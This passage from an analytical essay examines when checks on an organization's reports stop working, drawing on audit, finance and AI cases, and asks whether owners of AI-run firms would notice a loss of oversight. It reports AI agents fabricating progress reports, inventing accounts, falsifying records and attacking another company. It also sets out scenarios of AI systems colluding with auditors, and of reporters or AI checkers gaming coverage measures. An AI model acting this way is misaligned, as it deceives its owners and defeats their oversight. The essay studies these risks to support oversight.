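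| Case | What the verifier could no longer check | Signs | Decline began | Who declared it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English councils | Most accounts, while they were still current | Volume | July 2019 | Head of the National Audit Office, November 2024 | Over 5 years |
| Senegal | Whether the reported debt was complete | Access | 2019 | New government, September 2024 | About 5 years |
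| Client assets (dates for MF Global) | Where clients' property was | None at Lehman, access at MF Global | 26 October 2011 | Bankruptcy trustee, February 2012 | 15 weeks |
| Iran | The size and location of the uranium stock | Access, anchors | 13 June 2025 | IAEA, 30 July 2025 | 47 days |
| Space shuttle (dates for Challenger) | Whether the booster joints were safe, using what headquarters was told | Access | February 1984 | Presidential commission, 1986 | About 2 years |
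| Company boards (dates for Blue Bell) | Hygiene in the plants | Access | 2009 | Delaware Supreme Court, 2019 | About 10 years |
| AI-written mathematics | Most papers without proof code | Volume, ability | October 2026 | Nobody, and papers with code stayed checkable | None |
| OpenAI's agents | Part of what the agents did in July | Volume, access, anchors | Early July 2026 | Outside investigators, 26 August 2026 | About 7 weeks |
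| Anthropic's risk reports (dates for the August report) | Whether Anthropic would notice severe misalignment | Access | August 2026 | METR, 20 October 2026 | About 2 months |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The National Audit Office dates the councils' decline from 2017-18, which would add a year, although a shorter timetable explains that first dip. For Senegal, 2019 is only the first year the Court of Auditors examined, and Blue Bell's dates come from shareholders' allegations. The declarations are easier to date. Eichler (2024), in *NAO*, reported the first disclaimer of the national accounts on 27 November 2024, and Afronomicslaw's *Sovereign Debt News Update No. 140* dates the news from Senegal to a Reuters report in September 2024.

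People usually spoke up only after something had gone badly wrong, such as a bankruptcy, a shuttle accident, a deadly food recall or an attack on another company. In Senegal, they spoke up after an election. Only the councils' auditors and the nuclear inspectors had a rule written in advance for missing evidence. The inspectors' rule included a time limit, and they declared the check overdue within seven weeks, but the auditors' rule had no time limit until 2024. This table would not include failures that never caused a scandal, so reporting may well go unchecked for longer than these delays suggest.

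The first person to declare a failure may not know how large it is. In Senegal, the correction to the debt figure more than tripled within a year of the first announcement.

### No single sign is enough

Whether reports can be checked depends on more than their volume. A computer can verify any number of AI-written proofs if they come with code, and AI agents searched the OpenAI transcripts that three people could never have read. Checking can also fail when there is little to read. Even with unlimited time, an auditor of Senegal's ledger would have missed the loans that were not in it, and Blue Bell's board missed about ten positive listeria tests in 2014.

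Restricted access is the most common sign, present in seven of the nine cases. But the councils' auditors could examine the books and still fell years behind. The investigators at OpenAI relied on the company for every transcript, and found that most were missing by comparing the ones they received with the agents' message board. OpenAI had also supplied the messages, but it had not selected the two sets of records in the same way.

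The gap in ability between Boeing and its regulator mattered because the regulator knew too little about the MCAS software to judge the company's work on it. In mathematics the gap can be at least as wide, but a proof checker makes up for it. NASA's engineers understood O-rings well, but that did not prevent the Challenger accident.

Physical evidence did not prevent the problem either, even though engineers could directly measure the damage on the recovered boosters. Mathematical proofs involve no physical evidence, yet they are among the easiest claims to check.

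Lehman Brothers shows that checking can fail without any of the four signs. If a broker passes on a client's bond, every firm in the chain can have honest and correct books, yet none of those books shows who will return the bond. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, criticized risk management on similar grounds after the 2008 financial crisis began. He argued that risk management looked at firms one by one and ignored the risk in the connections between them, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's official assessment of university research.

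### A combined test

The four signs are therefore useful as reasons to look more closely, but a principal also needs to know whether a workable check exists. The cases suggest the following test. A claim is checkable if the verifier has at least one check that:

- fits within the verifier's throughput
- does not pass only through the reporter
- lies within the verifier's ability
- ends in a physical anchor, a third party's record or a certificate.

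Reporting as a whole has failed when the claims without any such check are material and pervasive.

A single check has to meet all four conditions. The parent of the copper pipe subsidiary could visit all 600 sites, which would meet every condition except the first. Or it could read a one-page summary in five minutes, but the summary comes from the subsidiary and doesn't lead to any evidence outside it. Together, the two checks meet every condition, but neither does alone, so the parent still can't verify the pipe.

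The second half of the test comes from auditing. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026) requires auditors who lack evidence to explain why they could not get it. If they disclaim an opinion, they must also describe any other problems that would have led them to modify it. Verifiers of other reports could also explain why a check failed, because the reason usually suggests the remedy. For example, more time will help if the check takes too long, but not if the reporter controls all the evidence.

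Individual accounts can still be reliable when the combined accounts are not. Gareth Davies disclaimed the Whole of Government Accounts for 2022-23 but continued to give assurance on each central government department's own accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog disclaims government's accounts for the first time*. But problems in some bodies' accounts can also delay others. The National Audit Office reported that two departments finished their 2021-22 accounts months late, partly because they were waiting for council auditors to check pension liabilities.

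The test gives the right answer for Lehman. The report on one bond is short, but checking it means going through several firms' books, which took administrators years. The test may be too strict for OpenAI's transcripts. It would rule out the comparison with the message board because both lists came from the company. That comparison was valuable with a cooperative reporter, but a dishonest reporter could have edited both lists.

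The shuttle is the hardest case for the test. Anyone with the flight files could have compared the O-ring damage with the predicted maximum, so the safety claim was probably checkable in June 1985. Nobody with the authority to stop the flights made proper use of that check. A principal can use the test to learn that a check is possible, but not whether anyone has done it or will act on the result.

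The test comes from these nine cases, so mostly fitting them is not evidence that it works elsewhere. A fair trial would apply it to organizations before anyone knew whether their reports were sound.

### Four measures to track

A principal can't run the full test on every claim each week, but it can track a few numbers. The most useful is probably coverage weighted by stakes:

coverage = stakes of the claims checked / stakes of all claims

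Coverage can depend heavily on how bodies are weighted. In the Whole of Government Accounts for 2024-25, 483 of more than 10,000 bodies supplied unaudited data or none, so coverage by number of bodies was about 95%. The Treasury estimates that those 483 held about 28% of the assets, so coverage by assets was closer to 72%.

Another measure is the share of evidence that did not come from the reporter. If this share falls, the reporter has more control over what the verifier sees, even if the total evidence grows. A bank's letter counts as outside evidence only if the bank sends it directly to the verifier.

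For each important claim, it is easy to record how long it has been since somebody independent saw the thing itself or a third party's record of it. Receiving another report does not count. The National Audit Office noted that 35% of English local bodies still had no audit opinion on their 2020-21 accounts a year after the deadline.

The last measure is the share of attempted checks that the verifier abandoned. Based on the backstop disclaimers reported in ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026), this share was at least 41% for English local bodies' 2024-25 accounts. Postponed checks also count. During the backlog, for example, the National Audit Office relaxed its timetable for value-for-money reports on councils so that auditors could concentrate on the accounts.

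### One company over two years

Suppose a pension fund owns a company that makes water pumps, and it pays an auditor for 600 hours of work a year. The fund estimates how much it could lose if each claim in the company's annual report were false:

| Claim | At stake, year 1 | At stake, year 2 | Auditor's best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps in the company's own warehouses | £40 million | £40 million | Count a sample (300 hours) |
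| Pumps in depots run by a sister company | £0 | £45 million | None, because the depots refuse visits |
| Money owed by customers | £30 million | £30 million | Write to customers (200 hours) |
| Bank balances and loans | £20 million | £20 million | Write to banks (50 hours) |
| Future repairs under warranty | £10 million | £15 million | None, because only the company records faults |
| Total | £100 million | £150 million | |

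The auditor does the same 550 hours of work on these claims in both years and finds no errors in either. The measures change as follows:

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Figures checked, by number | 180 of 200 (90%) | 209 of 220 (95%) |
| Coverage weighted by stakes | £90 million of £100 million (90%) | £90 million of £150 million (60%) |
| Evidence not supplied by the company | 400 of 1,000 items (40%) | 400 of 1,600 items (25%) |
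| Time since anyone independent saw the largest store | 1 month | No visit in the 10 months since it opened |
| Attempted checks abandoned | 2 of 50 (4%) | 11 of 55 (20%) |

In year 1, the only uncheckable claim is the cost of repairs. It is large enough to matter but confined to one item, so the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. In year 2, claims worth 40% of the total cannot practically be checked, which an auditor would probably consider pervasive. The company's reporting has failed as a whole, even though the share of figures checked has risen.

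The fund could order the sister company to open its depots, but this wouldn't be enough by itself. At the same rate of work, counting a sample there would take about 340 hours, and the auditor has only 50 left. With access and another 290 hours, coverage would return to 90%:

(£90 million + £45 million) / £150 million = 90%

### Is there a threshold?

A critic could argue that any line between working and failed reporting is arbitrary, because verifiability declines by degrees. The pump company's coverage fell gradually from 90% to 60%. Nothing in particular happened on the day its reporting "failed", and a company at 61% is hardly different from one at 59%.

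The critic is right that the exact position of such a line is usually arbitrary. But it may not matter much. Suppose the government had decided in 2016 to declare council audits a failure as soon as the share finished on time fell below a chosen level. The figures in the National Audit Office's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) and its later update give these dates:

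| Chosen level | Date of failure | Time before the first disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 58% to 87% | 31 July 2019 | 5 years 4 months |
| 46% to 57% | 30 November 2020 | 4 years |
| 10% to 45% | 30 September 2021 | 3 years 2 months |

Because the decline was steep, two people who disagreed about whether to set the level at 60% or 85% would have declared failure on the same day, and even a level of 10% would have given more than three years' warning. The choice of level would matter more in a slower decline, such as the IAEA's loss of its centrifuge records. The government also kept moving the deadlines. Auditors had two months to finish on time for 2020-21 and four months for 2021-22, when they finished 12% of audits on time, so a level is useful only if nobody can quietly redefine what it measures.

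Some thresholds are not arbitrary. If auditors can complete 470 audits a year, their backlog stays under control when they receive 460 a year but grows without limit when they receive 480, though the two situations look almost the same in the first year. A principal crosses a similar threshold when it loses its last independent source. Going from ten lenders' records to nine changes little, but with none, the principal can no longer use such records to discover an omission.

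Decisions also require a cutoff, even when verifiability is a matter of degree. A lender has to approve or refuse a loan, and an auditor has to choose an opinion, even though auditing standards set no percentage for "pervasive" and leave it to the auditor's judgment. A principal can measure coverage as a matter of degree and still commit to acting when it falls below a certain level.

### Auditable in form only

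A deeper objection comes from Power (1999), who argues in *The Audit Society* that political demands for accountability led organizations to make their performance auditable, and that people came to expect more of audits than they can deliver. An organization can produce procedures, logs and sign-offs for the auditor to inspect while the work they describe goes largely unexamined. If so, the pump company could do well on every measure without its owner learning anything more about the pumps.

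Power first made the argument in a 1994 paper, which Maltby (2007) examines closely in *There is no such thing as audit society*. In Power's account, auditors shifted from inspecting what people do to inspecting an organization's system for monitoring itself. The public expects more from an audit than it gets, and this gap, he argues, suits both auditors, who can charge for the higher expectations, and regulators, who appear to be in control.

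The English councils are good evidence for this. The government told the UK Parliament in a ministerial statement that the backstops had "successfully cleared the backlog", although auditors had cleared much of it by disclaiming opinions. In *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*, the government also lists bodies that miss the deadlines, but a council can presumably stay off the lists by publishing a disclaimer on time. The National Audit Office says that the national accounts for 2024-25 came out earlier than in any year since 2017-18, but only 5% of councils had submitted audited accounts on time (Dunton, 2026, *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year*).

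Maltby objects that Power never defines an audit, so his argument can treat very different kinds of checking as the same thing. Power's argument also leaves out the employees and creditors who would benefit if audits worked better. In 1997, for example, the accounting firm Ernst & Young found lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, in an audit that Nike had commissioned. An audit can therefore uncover serious problems even when the organization being audited pays for it.

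Auditors have publicly disclaimed hundreds of councils' accounts, so Power's further claim that the success or failure of an audit never becomes a public fact is too strong. Power's later work is less pessimistic about auditing. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) describes how keeping an audit trail teaches people to keep producing auditable accounts, but concludes that auditing is not inherently harmful and may add value. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) presents that model as an answer to earlier criticism.

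The last condition of the combined test is the best reply to Power. It requires a check to end in a physical anchor, a third party's record or a certificate. Looking at a panel's bolts meets this condition, but a mechanic's stamp saying the panel is finished does not. An organization that offers only procedures and sign-offs, however good, would fail the test.

The objection is harder to answer for the four measures, because a reporter can improve its scores without becoming easier to check. It can understate the stakes of claims it does not want examined, or steer the verifier toward easy checks so that few are abandoned. The principal therefore has to estimate the stakes and choose the checks without relying on the reporter's advice. That requires some knowledge of the business, which many owners and boards get mainly from the reports themselves.

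## Whether the owners of an AI-run organization would notice

Owners who know a business mainly through its reports have little to compare those reports with. AI agents could make this worse, because they can run the operations, keep the records and write the reports. No large organization has yet worked this way for several years, so the evidence on whether its owners would notice a loss of oversight comes from scenarios, economic theory and a few small trials.

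### Four scenarios in which checking fails

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, described an early version of this problem in *What failure looks like* (2019). The paper argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure, such as an investor's wealth on paper, but badly for goals that are hard to measure, such as the investor's real control over resources. It describes investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had an effect.

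At first, people correct such problems by choosing better measures and banning particular abuses. Once the system becomes too complex for them to correct by their own reasoning, they can no longer check it. They then hand the corrections to AI systems too, and these systems also pursue goals that are easy to measure. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

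Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) covers auditing in more detail. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. The owner finds out, and later AI training uses the corrected figures and heavily penalizes the fraud. Companies also audit the auditors and install many more cameras. These safeguards work until machines have built most of the sensors and the communications systems they rely on. By then, nobody can tell whether a factory makes consumer goods or weapons "except by asking another ML [machine learning] system".

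Visiting the factory doesn't help the owners, because people who take it apart can't work out what its components are for. Ordinary AI auditors tell the owners that there is no problem, while auditors trained to be more skeptical always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way a person would understand. The owners therefore need AI to interpret both what they see in the factory and what the auditors tell them.

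In a scenario from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), companies automate their management and trade mostly with one another. Because banks are too slow for them, they switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. In another version, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand more detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

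The switch to digital currencies is the weakest step in this scenario. Catalini, Hui and Wu point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the systems that settle digital payments could also carry proof of who approved and carried out the work. Auditors might then have better records than banks provide now, though those records still wouldn't show whether the goods in a warehouse matched the invoice.

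*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a scenario that does not require fraud. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes it as AI replacing people in the economy, culture and government until institutions slowly stop serving human interests. Leaders can no longer check AI's work when they depend on AI for the knowledge they would need to judge it. A passage quoted in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". A company's board could similarly end up asking its AI systems what counts as good performance, after the employees who might have disagreed have left.

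### Reasons to think owners would notice

Small failures, such as the factory's collusion with its auditors, would probably come first. Christiano thinks reality could easily be messier than the 2021 scenario, with AI systems committing widespread fraud much earlier, which owners would find hard to miss. He also says the scenario would be much less frightening if AI advanced more slowly, because people would have time to solve the problems.

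But owners who fix small failures can wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem. Suppose agents commit 100 frauds a year and the owners discover 60. If retraining eliminates every kind of fraud that the owners discovered, the number they discover falls to zero, but 40 frauds a year may continue. Christiano also warns that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a larger response.

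Outsiders can notice problems that owners miss. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Customers complain if their goods don't arrive, and rivals can buy a product and test it. These checks weaken as companies sell more to other automated companies, as happens in both Critch's scenario and Christiano's later one. They also don't cover everything, since a customer who is happy with a pump knows nothing about the pumps still in the warehouse.

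In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists know about agents, people paid to act for someone else. Agents can earn extra, he explains, when their employer can't see everything they know and do. But owners have long managed to employ experts who know more than the owners themselves, so an owner's ignorance alone does not imply catastrophe. The economic research on agents is mostly about people hiring other people, who differ from one another and have rivals willing to expose them. It is less reassuring if every adviser an owner could consult runs on the same AI model.

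*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand and fix it, with help from AI. It also argues that the few people who control the leading states and AI companies would want to know if they were losing power, and could ask truthful AI assistants. The post is very rough by its own description, and its guess is that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

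This argument depends on owners having truthful assistants and wanting to hear from them. The same post sketches a world in which most people prefer AI that reassures them and treat warnings as attacks on their status. Assistants in that world grow more accurate on questions whose answers people can check, but they play down future risks. An owner who tested such an assistant only on questions with known answers would conclude that it was trustworthy.

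Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. Real societies also contain opposition and conflict, which can slow a technology or change its direction. Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but he also stresses that they respond to events as they interpret them, as when customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. Owners could therefore revolt against accurate reports or accept false ones. They also couldn't learn from widespread unease about AI which of their own company's reports they could still check.

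### What a human check costs

Catalini and colleagues treat human checking as the scarce resource in an economy full of AI agents. Work gets cheaper to automate as computing power grows, but checking it still takes experts' time. In their model,

cost of checking = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether a result is right, which could be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. If checking a task costs more than the budget allows, companies have a reason to use the agents' work without checking it.

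Hiring better experts may not help, because their higher rates can outweigh the time they save. Suppose one reviewer needs four hours at $100 an hour, or $400, and another with twice the experience needs two hours at $300 an hour, or $600. An owner with a budget of $500 can't afford the better one. Experts may also become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by doing routine tasks that agents are taking over. A person who can judge one agent's output can't keep up with a hundred agents, so companies have to check samples.

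The model is theoretical and partly assumes its conclusion. Catalini and colleagues stop counting a check as human once it is measurable enough to automate, as with a software test, so the checks that remain are scarce by definition. This can exclude a lot of checking. In mathematics, for example, a computer can now check proofs that would take referees years to read. The prediction is more useful for work that has no such test, such as deciding whether a company's strategy is sound.

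AI can do some of that checking too. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, describes automated monitors that watch agents in real time, flag anomalies, and stop the work or alert a person. But Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can make more work look verifiable while adding errors, because they may share the blind spots of the agents they check. The Gradient Institute, a research organization, says such a failure "can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement". If an owner counted every claim an AI approved as checked, coverage might jump from 60% to 95% in a month without the company becoming any easier to check.

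### Two small businesses run by agents

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers.

The AI lost money. The Decoder reports that it turned down $100 for a product worth $15. According to Particle News, it also invented an account on the payment service Venmo and, on April 1, falsely insisted that it could deliver goods in person while wearing a blazer.

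These errors were easy to catch. A customer who tried to pay into the invented account would have found that it didn't work, and everyone in the office knew that Claudius was a program. Andon Labs handled the stock, so the owners could find out what was in the refrigerator without relying on Claudius.

A second phase used newer models, better software and additional machines in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, although people could still manipulate the agent and legal problems remained. Anthropic wrote that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" was still wide. The profit was progress, but it also removed an owner's most obvious reason to look closely.

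The journalist Evan Ratliff founded the company HurumoAI in the summer of 2025. He told Scientific American that all his co-founders and employees were AI agents. The five agents cost a couple of hundred dollars a month, according to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog. They were supposed to build Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time on the internet on the user's behalf.

The agents fabricated parts of their progress reports. In one phone call, the technology chief, an agent named Ash Roy, claimed that the app's performance on mobile phones was up 40%. Dataconomy quotes Ratliff saying that much of the reported activity "was all made up". Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025) adds that the agents brainstormed company retreats in the wilderness.

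Ratliff had created all of his colleagues, so he presumably knew that nobody could have done some of the work they described. Someone who had bought the company from him would have had to look for the test results to find that out. Ratliff told Ash to report only things that were real, but he couldn't verify the reports this way, because an agent that invents progress can also say that it is real.

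Both trials show that agents can produce false reports even when their owner doesn't want to be deceived. They also show that an owner close to a small business can catch crude falsehoods quickly. But we know only about the falsehoods that somebody caught, and newer models probably produce fewer crude ones. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, did not notice the agents' falsified records until their third visit.

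### Why a slow decline escapes notice

Suppose a company's coverage starts at 80% and falls by one point a month. Each month looks much like the last, but coverage is 68% after a year and 56% after two.

Random variation hides the decline further. If each monthly figure has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of

√2 × 3 ≈ 4.2 points

A one-point fall is far too small to stand out, but a 12-point fall over a year is almost three times the standard error. An owner who compared each month with the same month a year earlier would probably notice it.

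Factories have long had a faster method. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed an alarm that adds up small deviations until they amount to something. For coverage, the cumulative sum *S* changes each month as follows:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + shortfall − allowance)

The shortfall is how far coverage is below a fixed baseline, here 80%. The allowance is the shortfall that the owner is willing to ignore each month. With an allowance of 2 points and an alarm at 10, the steady decline gives these results:

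| Month | Coverage | Shortfall | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 76% | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 75% | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 74% | 6 | 10 |

The alarm sounds in month six, when coverage is still 74%. A simpler alarm that sounds when coverage falls below 70% would not go off until month 11. The cumulative sum also reacts immediately to a sudden 12-point drop. A lower alarm threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones.

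Moving the baseline can keep the alarm from ever sounding. If the owner measures each month's shortfall from the month before, the shortfall is always 1 and *S* stays at zero, even when coverage falls to 20%. If the owner resets the baseline to the latest figure every three months, the shortfalls run 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and *S* never rises above 1. If the owner resets it every four months, the alarm sounds, but only in month 20, when coverage is down to 60%. NASA's reviewers made a similar mistake when they compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted.

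Owners sometimes have good reasons to change a baseline, such as selling half of the business. They can still calculate *S* from the old baseline too, so that anyone can see what the change would otherwise hide. The verifier has to calculate the coverage figure, because if the agents calculate it, they can keep the alarm from going off by reporting 80% every month.

### Were the signs really there?

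Choosing the right baseline and alarm level is easy once the outcome is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those he had told that the British won gave it about 57%.

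Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the outcome it was given as more likely than people who had been told no outcome did. In a further experiment he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but the effect, which psychologists call hindsight bias, remained.

Later research supports the finding. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found a moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In 2021, researchers repeated one of Fischhoff's original experiments and found the bias again.

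Claims that a failure had visible warning signs, including those about the councils, Senegal and the space shuttle, therefore deserve some skepticism. Documents written before the outcome, such as the figures for late council audits, are better evidence than later recollections. But such documents can mislead too, because investigators tend to quote the warnings that came true.

Suppose that 5% of organizations have reporting that is about to fail, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90% of those and in 30% of the rest. The chance that an organization with the sign is about to fail is

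(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

Someone who studied only failures would see the sign in nine cases out of ten and might think it almost conclusive. A 14% probability still justifies an extra check, but not closing a business. Researchers could estimate such rates more fairly by giving reviewers anonymous histories of both failed and sound organizations, cut off before anyone knew how each turned out.

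### Making the change visible in time

Owners can partly protect themselves from hindsight bias and moving baselines by writing down their limits beforehand, as the nuclear inspectors did with their one-month deadline. For instance, an owner might require an independent person to visit the largest warehouse at least every six months, and record who may change that rule. But agents could reorganize the business so often that such rules stop fitting it. The owner would then have to rewrite them, and might move the baseline without meaning to.

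Regular tracing would help with this. Each month, the verifier picks one claim at random and follows it back to something outside the reporter's control, such as goods on a shelf or a payment in a customer's own records. If 10% of claims can't be traced, the chance of picking at least one of them in 12 attempts is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

If 25% can't be traced, the chance is 97%. The verifier should also record how long each attempt takes. If tracing a delivery used to take three hours and now takes three days, checking is getting harder even though every attempt still succeeds. To test whether the reports are complete, the verifier should start some attempts from a real delivery or building and check that it appears in them.

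Tracing might even have given a warning in Christiano's factory scenario. People there could follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain but couldn't tell what it was for. If the owners had agreed beforehand that this counted as a failed check, they would have had a clear signal while they could still "shut the whole thing down", though competition might have stopped them from acting on it. People in Critch's scenario also can't act on what they learn, because by the time they are certain that the companies are working against their interests, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

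News of a failed check also needs to reach someone with the power to act. Managers may not want to report bad news, and directors who suspect it have a legal reason not to ask, so the verifier should have a duty to declare failure to the owners when the alarm sounds or a set number of traces fail. The verifier would not have to accuse anyone of dishonesty. The owners would need a deadline for responding, or the declaration could go unanswered for as long as the warnings about Iran did.

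Companies may not adopt these measures voluntarily. Catalini and colleagues argue that a company that checks its agents pays the full cost, while others get much of the benefit through its tools and experience. Companies therefore check too little unless they have to pay for the harm their agents cause. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would give them a reason to spend more on checking. Tracing one claim a month is cheap enough that many owners could start before any new law passes.
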